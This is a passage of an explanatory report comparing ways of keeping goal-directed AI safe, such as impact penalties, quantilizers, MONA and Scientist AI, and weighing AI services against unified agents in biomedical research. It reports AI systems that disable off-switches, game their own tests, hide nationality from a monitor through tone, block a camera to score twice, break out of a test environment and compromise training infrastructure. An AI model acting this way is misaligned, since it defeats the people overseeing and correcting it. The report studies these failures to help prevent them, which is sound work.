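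Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. The table compares an ordinary learning agent, the full method, and a version that penalizes the agent only for losing abilities.

| The agent should avoid | Ordinary agent | Full method | Charging only for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
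| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet that was already moving | Passed | Passed | Passed |

As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, though none described the side effects. This supports the idea that the ability to reach one goal is correlated with the ability to reach many others. However, the full method had a perfect model of each grid world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off-switch, because comparing one step at a time made the effect look small.

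The tests also showed that an overly cautious agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue anything else, so the penalty for finishing was exactly λ. The reward for finishing was 1, which made the net reward 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest that designers could lower λ until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this procedure unsafe, and success on small grids doesn't show that the useful range of λ would be wide in a hospital.

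*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set a threshold from past results, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would suit a system that suggests doses, since doctors can record its errors and the system can become more cautious. The guarantee is much less reassuring if a single error could be catastrophic.

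In cancer research, attainable utility preservation would permit an approved experiment with ordinary supplies. It would discourage using up the last samples of a rare tumour, or buying a hundred laboratories, since extra resources help with almost any goal. But it measures what the agent can do rather than what happens to people. It would heavily penalise a breakthrough that made the agent much more capable, yet might barely penalise lying to a patient on a consent form, because the lie might hardly change the agent's abilities.

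### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer changes how a system chooses among plans. It starts from a trusted distribution, for example the plans that human researchers might propose, each weighted by how likely they are to propose it. The system ranks these plans by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. If P(a) is the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

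P(a) / q if a is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. This limits the expected harm. Let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never less than zero. Then

expected harm = Σ over the top fraction of c(a) × P(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all plans of c(a) × P(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. Suppose that one in a million of the researchers' plans would cause a catastrophe, and that q is 0.01. In the worst case, every catastrophic plan ranks in the top hundredth, and the quantilizer picks one with probability 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in ten thousand. This limit holds even if nobody knows which plans are catastrophic or what kind of catastrophe to look for. An ordinary maximizer has no such limit, because it always picks the top plan, which might be catastrophic. Taylor also showed that no other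 strategy with the same limit on harm does better at the task.

A simple way to get the same limit in practice is to have the system draw 100 plans from the trusted distribution and keep the best. The chance that it keeps a catastrophic plan is at most the chance that it drew one, which is again no more than one in ten thousand.

But the limit applies to good results as well. If researchers' plans cure cancer one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 cures it at most one time in ten million. To allow a 50% chance of a cure, the designers would have to lower q to two in a billion. The limit on the probability of catastrophe would then be 0.000001 / 0.000000002, or 500, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In general, a quantilizer can make success likely and still guarantee a low risk only if success is much more common than catastrophe in the trusted distribution.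 This is plausible for choosing which approved drugs to combine in the next trial, but not for finding a general cure in one attempt.

Repeated choices also add risk, as MIRI notes. A thousand choices, each with a risk of one in ten thousand, could add up to a risk of about 10%. The increase can be larger if a harm requires several actions in a row. With q = 0.01, each action can become 100 times as likely, so a harmful pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. The designers could avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a complete programme once, but they would then need to know which programmes to trust.

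*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from, and cautions that lowering q (its own notation differs) can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to use quantilization in the systems it builds. Taylor's answer to a related worry was that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if the trusted distribution made doing so bizarre. That would be the case for a distribution based on today's researchers, but not for one based on researchers who routinely hand decisions to powerful AI systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it studies, so choosing at random is reassuring only if there is a good reason to trust the distribution.

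*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to a household robot whose reward signal is falsely high in some places. The robot explores, finds every place where the signal is high, and picks one at random. If the signal is wrong only in the shower and correctly high in many other places, the robot will probably pick a good one. Picking at random won't help if nearly all the high readings are false. Training such a system for complicated work is also difficult, and a participant in a Forethought discussion calls it an open problem.

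A quantilizer doing cancer research would therefore not rule out any action completely, but it would be extremely unlikely to kidnap test subjects, because researchers almost never propose that. Harms that researchers commonly cause, such as running trials too small to prove anything, could become up to a hundred times as common if they raised the score.

### Rewarding only plans that people understand

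Quantilizers stay close to what people already do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out to let a system go beyond this while still following plans that people understand. Their method, from Google DeepMind, changes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for later rewards as well as its own:

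r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Counting later rewards helps a system learn to plan, but it also allows what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. Suppose a system first designs a toxicity test and then designs drugs that have to pass it. A lax test makes the drugs easier to design, so ordinary training rewards the system for designing a lax test, even if no human notices the flaw.

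MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It gives each action only two rewards:

r(immediate) + r(approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The system is then rewarded for a toxicity test according to how a panel of toxicologists rates it, and gains nothing from the drugs that later pass the test. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the panel.

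One experiment closely resembles this example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, sometimes with the same answer every time, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times. Because the model was already good at such problems, they had to start by prompting it to be a "bad programmer", and they acknowledge that this affected how it learned.

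In another experiment, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, but it almost never set off the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one case, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality to English. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

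The remaining experiment used a grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice. The fully myopic agent pushed in a single box and finished. When noise was added to the approval, agents needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without cheating.

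The method works only if approval does not depend on outcomes. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by the result a fixed copy of the model got from it, instead of by the overseer's opinion. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its writing. This matters in medicine, where the natural way to judge a research plan is to see whether it works. A MONA system could read the results of past experiments before proposing the next one. But the designers could not reward an early proposal for leading to a drug that succeeded eight years later.

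Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can miss good strategies that people don't foresee. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA system would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it in advance. It would probably also miss a treatment if no oncologist could see the point of it. The researchers proved that MONA performs at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do after each action. The system can therefore outperform people, but its performance depends on how well they judge actions in advance.

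MONA also does not control single actions. A system could win approval for a useless experiment by describing it persuasively, and nobody could judge a step as large as "run the entire ten-year programme". In cancer research, the method would permit a series of experiments that a panel can assess one at a time. It would remove the reward for tampering with an early test to make a later result look better, but would not guarantee that the system never did so. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

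### A system that explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI that has no goals in the world. One part of this "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, and it would not learn by acting on the world to get results.

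They make their case without equations, but the underlying calculation is standard in statistics. The system weighs each theory's prediction by how likely the theory is:

P(answer | data) = Σ over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose an AI system has three theories about a new compound (the probabilities here are invented). The tumour may depend entirely on the protein that the compound blocks (50%), it may have a second way to grow (30%), or the compound may never reach the tumour (20%). If the compound's chance of shrinking the tumour is 80% under the first theory, 30% under the second and 10% under the third, its overall chance is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.02, or 51%.

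The same probabilities can help researchers choose an experiment. Measuring how much of the compound gets into the tumour would test the third theory and may be worth doing before an expensive trial. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific discovery does not need agents trained by reinforcement learning, because people could use the system's estimates to decide what to test.

Predictions can affect the world, however. If the system announces that a trial will fail, patients may leave and make the prediction come true. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. They also want a fixed training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Training would then have a single best solution, and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. They contrast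 this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. The paper is a research plan, so these claims rest on argument, and much depends on whether developers can make such a system as capable as the agents it would replace.

Bengio and colleagues would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other developers' agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability of various harms and block the action if the risk was too high. In cancer research, the Scientist AI could explain tumours, predict toxicity and compare experiments without having a purchasing account or patients of its own. As a guardrail, it could stop a laboratory agent from running a dangerous protocol.

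As with the Parkinson's plans that Taylor and colleagues described, people could still carry out a harmful programme because the system had correctly rated it the most likely to work. The guardrail could give an honest estimate of the damage only if somebody had first included forests among the harms it checks for.

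## The case for giving the whole goal to one capable agent

If an AI system only predicts and explains, people have to do the rest of the research, and some writers on AI doubt that this arrangement could last. They expect an agent that plans and carries out the research to do better work, sooner, than a predictor or a collection of services. A separate argument is that such an agent could be safe if it understood what people meant by "cure cancer" and let them correct it. The first argument is about what developers will build, so a person can accept it and still hope they build something else.

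### Work that does not come apart

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed with much of Drexler's forecast. He thought AI services could replace people at most difficult intellectual jobs well before any single system outperformed people at nearly everything. But he doubted that services would remain the best way to do hard work, partly because much of it can't be split into separate tasks.

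His example was the essay he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and a service that writes essays. The same problem can arise in cancer research. In the invented table of tasks, one service chooses the proteins and another later measures how the compounds affect tumour cells. If the measurements suggest that the choice of protein was wrong, somebody has to understand both jobs well enough to notice.

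Ngo objected to requiring that people design, or at least understand, a system's parts and connections, not to the system having parts. Developers were already getting better results from end-to-end training, in which a system learns a whole task from input to final result and works out the intermediate steps. He thought this was because people aren't clever enough to understand the best ways of organizing thought. On this view, when the first service hands over a readable list of twenty proteins, whatever it learned but could not put into the list is lost. But Drexler can't simply drop the requirement that people know what each part does. Ngo pointed out that without it, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be as unsafe as any other agent.

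Drexler replies, as he did about engineering design, that a single agent would have to go through the same steps internally. He adds that the people who run a chemical plant, from chemists to financial managers, need little of one another's knowledge from day to day, so merging their jobs would gain little and would make the organization of the work "opaque". In a unified cancer agent, nobody could check the list of proteins or replace a faulty toxicity test.

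Drexler's most interesting evidence is a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few small networks out of thousands. The networks started with the same design and specialized during training. So even translating a sentence, which looks like a single task, divided into parts. But no engineer chose the specialities, and Drexler calls them "peculiar". The example supports his view that work divides, but also Ngo's doubt that people would recognize the pieces. Measuring how much a research team loses by insisting on readable hand-offs would take experiments on research itself.

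### Shared abilities and fast learning

Ngo also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. Even if the work can be divided, a system that designs trials and one that criticizes them would both need to read papers, reason about causes and spot mistakes, so it would be more efficient to build these abilities once.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing the shared abilities costs $100 million and training for each job costs another $1 million. Six separate systems would cost $606 million, while one system that learned all six jobs would cost $106 million. The saving comes from sharing abilities, which does not require the jobs to share a goal. A developer could train the single system and still run it as six services, each with its own budget and deadline. Ngo's argument is therefore much stronger against Drexler's 2019 picture of specialized systems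 than against his later one, in which a single model can fill many roles.

Ngo also expected that a system able to learn new tasks as quickly as people do would outperform specialist systems that need retraining. He thought such a system would be the kind of general intelligence that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

Drexler treats fast learning as one more service. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and services as tiles that each cover part of it. Software can represent a task and a service as lists of numbers, t and s, and measure how well they match by the angle between them:

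similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs. A request to predict kidney damage might land near a service that predicts liver damage, which developers could adapt. If nothing is close enough, the request goes to a slower service that trains a new one. If that fails, it goes to services that do AI research. The matching is quick. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds.

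The training takes time, though, and the first request in a new area also uses data and computing power. This hardly matters for ranking compounds, but it could matter a great deal when patients in a trial develop a side effect that no service has been trained to handle. An agent that learned as it worked might respond sooner.

Machines can also learn quickly by pooling their experience in a way people can't. N robots doing similar work gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one robot would need. A thousand laboratory robots could collect in a day what one would collect in almost three years. Drexler's own example is self-driving cars, which improve through central training on the whole fleet's experience. Developers can also test the improved software before releasing it, which they can't do with an agent that changes itself on the job.

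Ngo sums up his objections by arguing that powerful services are hard to make individually safe, and weak ones are hard to combine "in a way that's competitive with unified agents". He expects unified agents to overtake services eventually because they will be more efficient internally and will work harder at improving themselves. However, he also thinks a superintelligence made of services is significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, so he is not recommending unified agents. Drexler's position in 2019 was closer to Ngo's than his talk of weak incentives suggests. He thought it likely that somebody would build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dream of doing so.

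### Why tools might give way to agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, gives two further reasons to expect agents to win out over "tool" AIs, which only provide information. One of its examples of a tool is a program that learns which chemical structures make useful drugs and leaves doctors to run the trials.

The economic reason is that people are slow. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if one step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. If a person's checks account for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. In the invented cancer programme, the six services took 94 days and the six approvals took 84.

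| Speed of the services | Services | Approvals | Total | Gain in speed from dropping the approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 94 days | 84 days | 178 days | 1.9 times |
| Ten times faster | 9.4 days | 84 days | 93.4 days | 9.9 times |
| A hundred times faster | 0.94 days | 84 days | 84.94 days | 90 times |

The approvals take no longer than before, but the temptation to drop them grows as AI improves. Gwern adds that at some point the people involved may not contribute much. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting human errors, including slips of the mouse.

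This argument is weaker in medicine than in chess or trading. Tumour cells grow at their own pace, so the laboratory work would not become a hundred times faster. If the programme also includes a trial that follows patients for five years, approvals take up only about 4% of the total time, so dropping them would save very little. The pressure to drop approvals would be strongest in early computer work, such as choosing proteins, and weakest in trials, where approvals protect patients most directly. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

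Gwern also writes that people want "a money pump" rather than excellent advice on which shares to buy. Drexler uses almost the same example as a warning. A system that learns from rewards, has access to the internet and aims to maximize the money flowing into an account could bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. Demand for an agent is good evidence that someone will try to build it, but not that other people will welcome it.

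Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest dose of a compound that kills tumour cells in a dish, to within a thousandth of the range they are testing. If they fix the doses in advance, they need about 1,000 evenly spaced tests. A system that chooses each dose after seeing the last result can halve the remaining range with each test, so it needs only ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching a precision of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tests instead of about 1/ε. Real experiments are noisier, but choosing one's own data still helps. AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

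Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool: an agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

None of this requires an open-ended goal. The system that finds the right dose in ten tests could be a bounded service, with one compound, one dish and permission to choose the next dose. AlphaGo explored freely within the game of Go. Gwern's argument defeats a ban on all action, but Drexler never proposed one; he allows services to act within the limits of their task. His proposal would be weaker if the most useful choices, such as dropping the compound and studying a different disease for clues,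 lay outside any limits people could set in advance.

An AI asked only to plan might also recommend that an agent carry out the plan. *Tools want to become agents* considers asking a tool AI for the best plan that stays within its controller's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be better than anyone else at carrying out the plan. A funder who asked for a ten-year cancer programme could receive a sensible budget and a recommendation that the AI direct the work. The funder could refuse, but the programme might then be slower.

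### Alexander's three questions

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) found Drexler's vision plausible but left three questions open. The first was whether tasks with few precedents need an agent. Alexander's example was planning a defence against nuclear attack, where people fall back on common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler agreed that such tasks might need broad models of the world and the ability to learn on the fly, but denied that a system with these abilities had to be an agent.

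Alexander's second question was whether agents might be easier to train than services. Developers might let AI systems practise in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo practised Go. Such training would resemble human evolution and might produce human-like drives before the designers noticed.

The development of language models has partly settled both questions. The models acquired broad knowledge by predicting text, without being trained in a simulated world. This supports Drexler's view, since predicting the next word is a very limited task. But the text they learned from was full of people pursuing goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict.

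The third question was how far anyone can separate agency from thinking. People constantly decide what to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. Alexander noted that AI had solved hard problems without doing this in an agent-like way, and wondered whether systems that did would eventually do better. Developers now appear to expect that they will. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, sometimes on tasks that would take a person several hours, and nobody could specify every step of such a task beforehand. People still give these agents their tasks, so the example shows that useful thinking involves many small choices, but not that the system must also choose the goal.

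Alexander also suspected that if services were less effective than agents, people would feel pressure to build agents. He knew Drexler disagreed but could not see why, and he reached no conclusion.

### Trusting an agent that understands the goal

Competition could explain why developers build a unified agent, but not why anyone should trust it to cure cancer. People can argue for trusting it by comparing it to a good scientist. A foundation that hires a good scientist to work on cancer does not write into her contract that she must not kidnap patients or clear forests, because she knows what the foundation means, cares about patients and forests herself, and stops when the ethics committee tells her to. An AI system with the same qualities would already care about the variables that Soares's instruction left out. People could give it the plain instruction without adding limits, because the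 system would already observe them.

An agent given the whole goal could also deal with problems that the people who wrote the limits had not foreseen. If the tumour cells in the laboratory turned out to be contaminated, a service told to run the approved protocols might spend thirty days producing worthless measurements, while an agent that cared about the cure would stop and tell somebody. Dividing the work also does not remove the need for alignment, since one model may fill every role and have the same flawed motives in each.

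The argument requires an agent that both understands what people want and is motivated to do it, and Soares showed that understanding does not guarantee motivation. If the agent's motives are slightly wrong, its willingness to accept correction is supposed to let people fix them. But developers would have to instil that willingness despite Bostrom's convergent goals, which would push the agent to resist correction.

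OpenAI is working towards a system with much of this freedom, though in AI research rather than medicine. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes the 2028 system as an AI that could handle entire research projects autonomously. Fortune (2026) adds that it could set its own research questions. Such a system's task would be nearly as broad as the kind Soares feared.

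OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date and describes the aim more cautiously, as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. OpenAI argues that such a researcher could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI. The argument is attractive but partly circular, because people would need to trust the system's alignment work before that work could give them grounds to trust the system. Human supervision is meant to solve this problem, but it can do so only while people are able to check the results.

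OpenAI has reached the first goal, by its own measurements. People decide what needs doing, and its "research intern" can carry out well-defined tasks under their direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

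That is much closer to Drexler's services than to a scientist with her own programme. OpenAI reports that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal part of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. At that rate, about 2,000 hours of such tasks, or one working year, would need more than 125 interventions. The figures are rough because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out uncertain cases. They suggest that in 2026 an agent could not yet run a long research programme alone, though success rates were rising.

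OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, and warns that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In July, the company temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that agents had compromised it. OpenAI can reasonably hope to build an agent that can be trusted with as much freedom as a scientist, but it has not shown that it can do so.

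Some critics accept the commercial argument for capable agents but not the argument that they can be trusted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that laboratories make their systems more agent-like because users want it, but denies that engineers can make such systems docile just by wanting them to be. One example it gives is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and so was helpful in a sense. The same initiative that would lead a good agent to report contaminated cells can also lead it to exceed its authority.

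Drexler replies that putting everything into one agent makes alignment harder. Developers would still have to make sure that it tested toxicity honestly and wrote clear consent forms, just as they would with separate services. They would also have to give it overall goals that motivated every useful task and no harmful ones. Developers can test separate services one at a time, but a single agent with broad goals may have reasons to deceive its testers.

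The comparison with a scientist also leaves out the institutions that oversee her. The foundation gives her a budget and a fixed term, other scientists review her results, and a regulator can stop her trial. These controls apply even when the foundation trusts her completely, because honest people make mistakes and a foundation can misjudge whom it hires. An AI agent under the same controls would have a broad goal but limited resources and permissions, and people would still decide whether each expensive or dangerous step went ahead.

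## Can a research goal be divided without losing the result?

Ngo doubted that hard intellectual work can be divided into separate tasks, while Drexler pointed out that laboratories and engineering firms divide it every day. Some evidence has appeared since 2025. Several teams have built AI systems for biomedical research that divide the work among separate roles, and other researchers have compared the scores of single agents and groups of agents on the same tasks.

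Ought, a research non-profit, began testing the idea around 2018, before these systems existed, in experiments on what it called factored cognition. It used people because the language models of the time were too weak. Each participant saw only a small piece of a larger problem, worked on it briefly and passed on a written answer. Ought wanted to know whether enough small contributions could add up to reasoning that normally takes one person a long time. The newer systems use AI models instead of people, and laboratories have tested some of their answers.

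### Proposing and criticizing treatments

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that comes close to the separation of roles in Drexler's open agency model. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. A Supervisor agent assigns work and computing time to other agents, which propose hypotheses, review them as a journal referee would, compare them in pairs in a tournament, and rewrite the winners. Another agent collects recurring criticisms and passes them back to the rest. The system does not run experiments itself.

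The team tried Co-Scientist on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, asking it for existing drugs that might also work against AML. Oncologists chose five of the thirty highest-ranked suggestions, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of the three, binimetinib, had already done poorly on its own in a trial with patients whose AML had returned or resisted other drugs, though Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in the disease.

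The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for a control line without leukaemia. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the control cells more readily than it harmed those two. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one cell line, five of them worked better than the drugs' separate effects would predict, but in another only three clearly did.

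Four of the eight single drugs had a useful effect in a lab dish. Nobody tested eight drugs that the oncologists had picked without Co-Scientist, so it is hard to know how much of the success came from the system and how much from the people who chose from its list.

Two further tests had the same mixture. For liver fibrosis, experts selected three of the targets Co-Scientist proposed, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue. For antibiotic resistance, Co-Scientist took two days to propose an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, and its top hypothesis matched a result that a research group had not yet published. This is impressive, but the group already knew that the question had a good answer, and researchers usually don't know that when they choose a question.

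Some evidence suggests that dividing the work into roles helped. Gottweis and colleagues found that letting the reviewing agent search the web stopped implausible hypotheses from getting through, and that repeated rewriting improved the proposals. However, they measured much of the improvement with Co-Scientist's own tournament ratings. On those ratings, two ordinary reasoning models of the time, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive while using far less computing power. Experts also ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three single models on eleven research goals. Co-Scientist came first overall with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected if the experts had ranked the four systems at random.

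*The Virtual Lab* describes a Stanford system in which a principal-investigator agent leads team meetings with other agents, including a chemist, a computer scientist and a critic. The agents also hold separate meetings for particular tasks, and a human researcher gives high-level feedback. According to Stanford University (2025), James Zou's team asked the system for a better way to make a vaccine against the virus that causes COVID-19. The agents combined existing protein-modelling programs and used them to design 92 nanobodies, small proteins meant to bind to the virus. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* reports that the work took a few days and that two of the designs showed particular promise against newer strains in tests by John Pak's laboratory.

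Two successes out of 92 may be a good record for a design service, because a laboratory can discard the other 90. Drexler's approach is best suited to easily checked jobs like this one.

### Acting on laboratory results

Most research needs more than one round of proposals. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads the results of one experiment before suggesting the next. The system, built at FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, uses two agents to search the literature and another to analyse data.

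The researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, and chose one treatment strategy, helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed thirty drugs. The researchers tested five and uploaded the measurements. After Robin interpreted them, the researchers tested ten more of its suggestions, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

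People ran every experiment. They also replaced the material Robin had suggested for the cells to swallow with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They told the data agent what kind of analysis to perform, and they acknowledge that the agent depends heavily on instructions from experts.

Errors can go unnoticed when one service hands its results to another. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found 1.75-fold. Both analyses found that the drug helps, but one figure is more than four times the other. In this case a person had redone the calculation. If Robin's analysis had gone straight to another service that chooses which drug to develop, that service would have received a number without the judgements behind it. Ngo's worry about losing what doesn't fit into the report applies to errors as well as insights.

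Robin also provided some unexpected evidence for Drexler's side. The original version used an agent to decide which tool to call next. It nearly always called them in the same order, so the team replaced it with a fixed script, which was more stable and easier to use. At least for finding new uses for old drugs, the coordinator did not need to be an agent. Ranking the drugs was also easy to hand over to an AI judge. The judge's top ten included, on average, about seven of the experts' top ten. When it was shown the same pair of hypotheses again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts.

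### Putting the pieces together

A project that divides well can still fail when somebody has to combine the results. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the combining step separately in *Kosmos*, a paper on the system of the same name from the company Edison Scientific. The system takes a research goal and a dataset from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. Many copies of a data-analysis agent and a literature agent work in parallel, and in an average run they read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. Their findings go into a shared "world model", a structured record that the system uses to choose the next tasks. This is a fairly direct attempt at the problem Ngo described, of keeping an overall impression in view while working on the parts.

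Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They confirmed 47 of the 55 statements based on data analysis (85.5%) and 23 of the 28 based on the literature (82.1%), but only 11 of the 19 that interpreted the two together (57.9%).

Some of the third group's errors could come from the other two. If a combined statement relies on one analysis and one claim from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The measured rate is lower, which hints that combining them adds mistakes. The evidence is weak because, with only 19 statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

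"Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery" presents seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings that Kosmos had not accessed, and four were new. The checks on the new ones mostly used other datasets or repeated analyses, not new experiments. Collaborating scientists estimated that a full run did work that would have taken them about six months. A separate estimate of 4.1 months assumes 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, so it measures the amount of reading and programming, regardless of whether the work was worth doing.

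The scientists still had to prepare the data, and for some of the discoveries, preparing it differently led Kosmos to different results. They could not redirect a run once it had started. In the Alzheimer's study, they let Kosmos continue for 35 rounds, decided that its account after round 8 made more sense, and wrote new titles and summaries for the final report. They also had to find the mistakes. A typical report has three or four narratives with 25 claims each. At the measured accuracy, about five claims in each narrative would be wrong, and the report does not mark which ones.

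None of these four projects reported a trial in patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which discusses the 2026 publications on Co-Scientist and Robin, proposes the suitably modest claim that, under expert guidance, the system generated candidates that worked in laboratory tests. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cites an AI-assisted project that went further. It used text mining and several data sources to choose a protein called TNIK as a drug target, and progressed to Phase 2 trials, which look for signs that a drug works in patients. This shows that a bounded task, choosing a target, can contribute to a long programme run by people and institutions, but not that the programme went better than an undivided one would have.

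### One agent or several

Comparing divided and undivided work requires giving both the same task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents. They kept the tools and instructions the same and matched the computing budgets, so each agent in a group got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

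They tried four kinds of group. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralized groups had a coordinator that assigned tasks and reviewed the results. Decentralized agents discussed the problem with one another, and hybrid groups combined discussion with a coordinator. The table gives the average success rates and the changes from the single agent's score.

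| Tasks | Single agent | Best group | Change with best group | Change with worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common business activities | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
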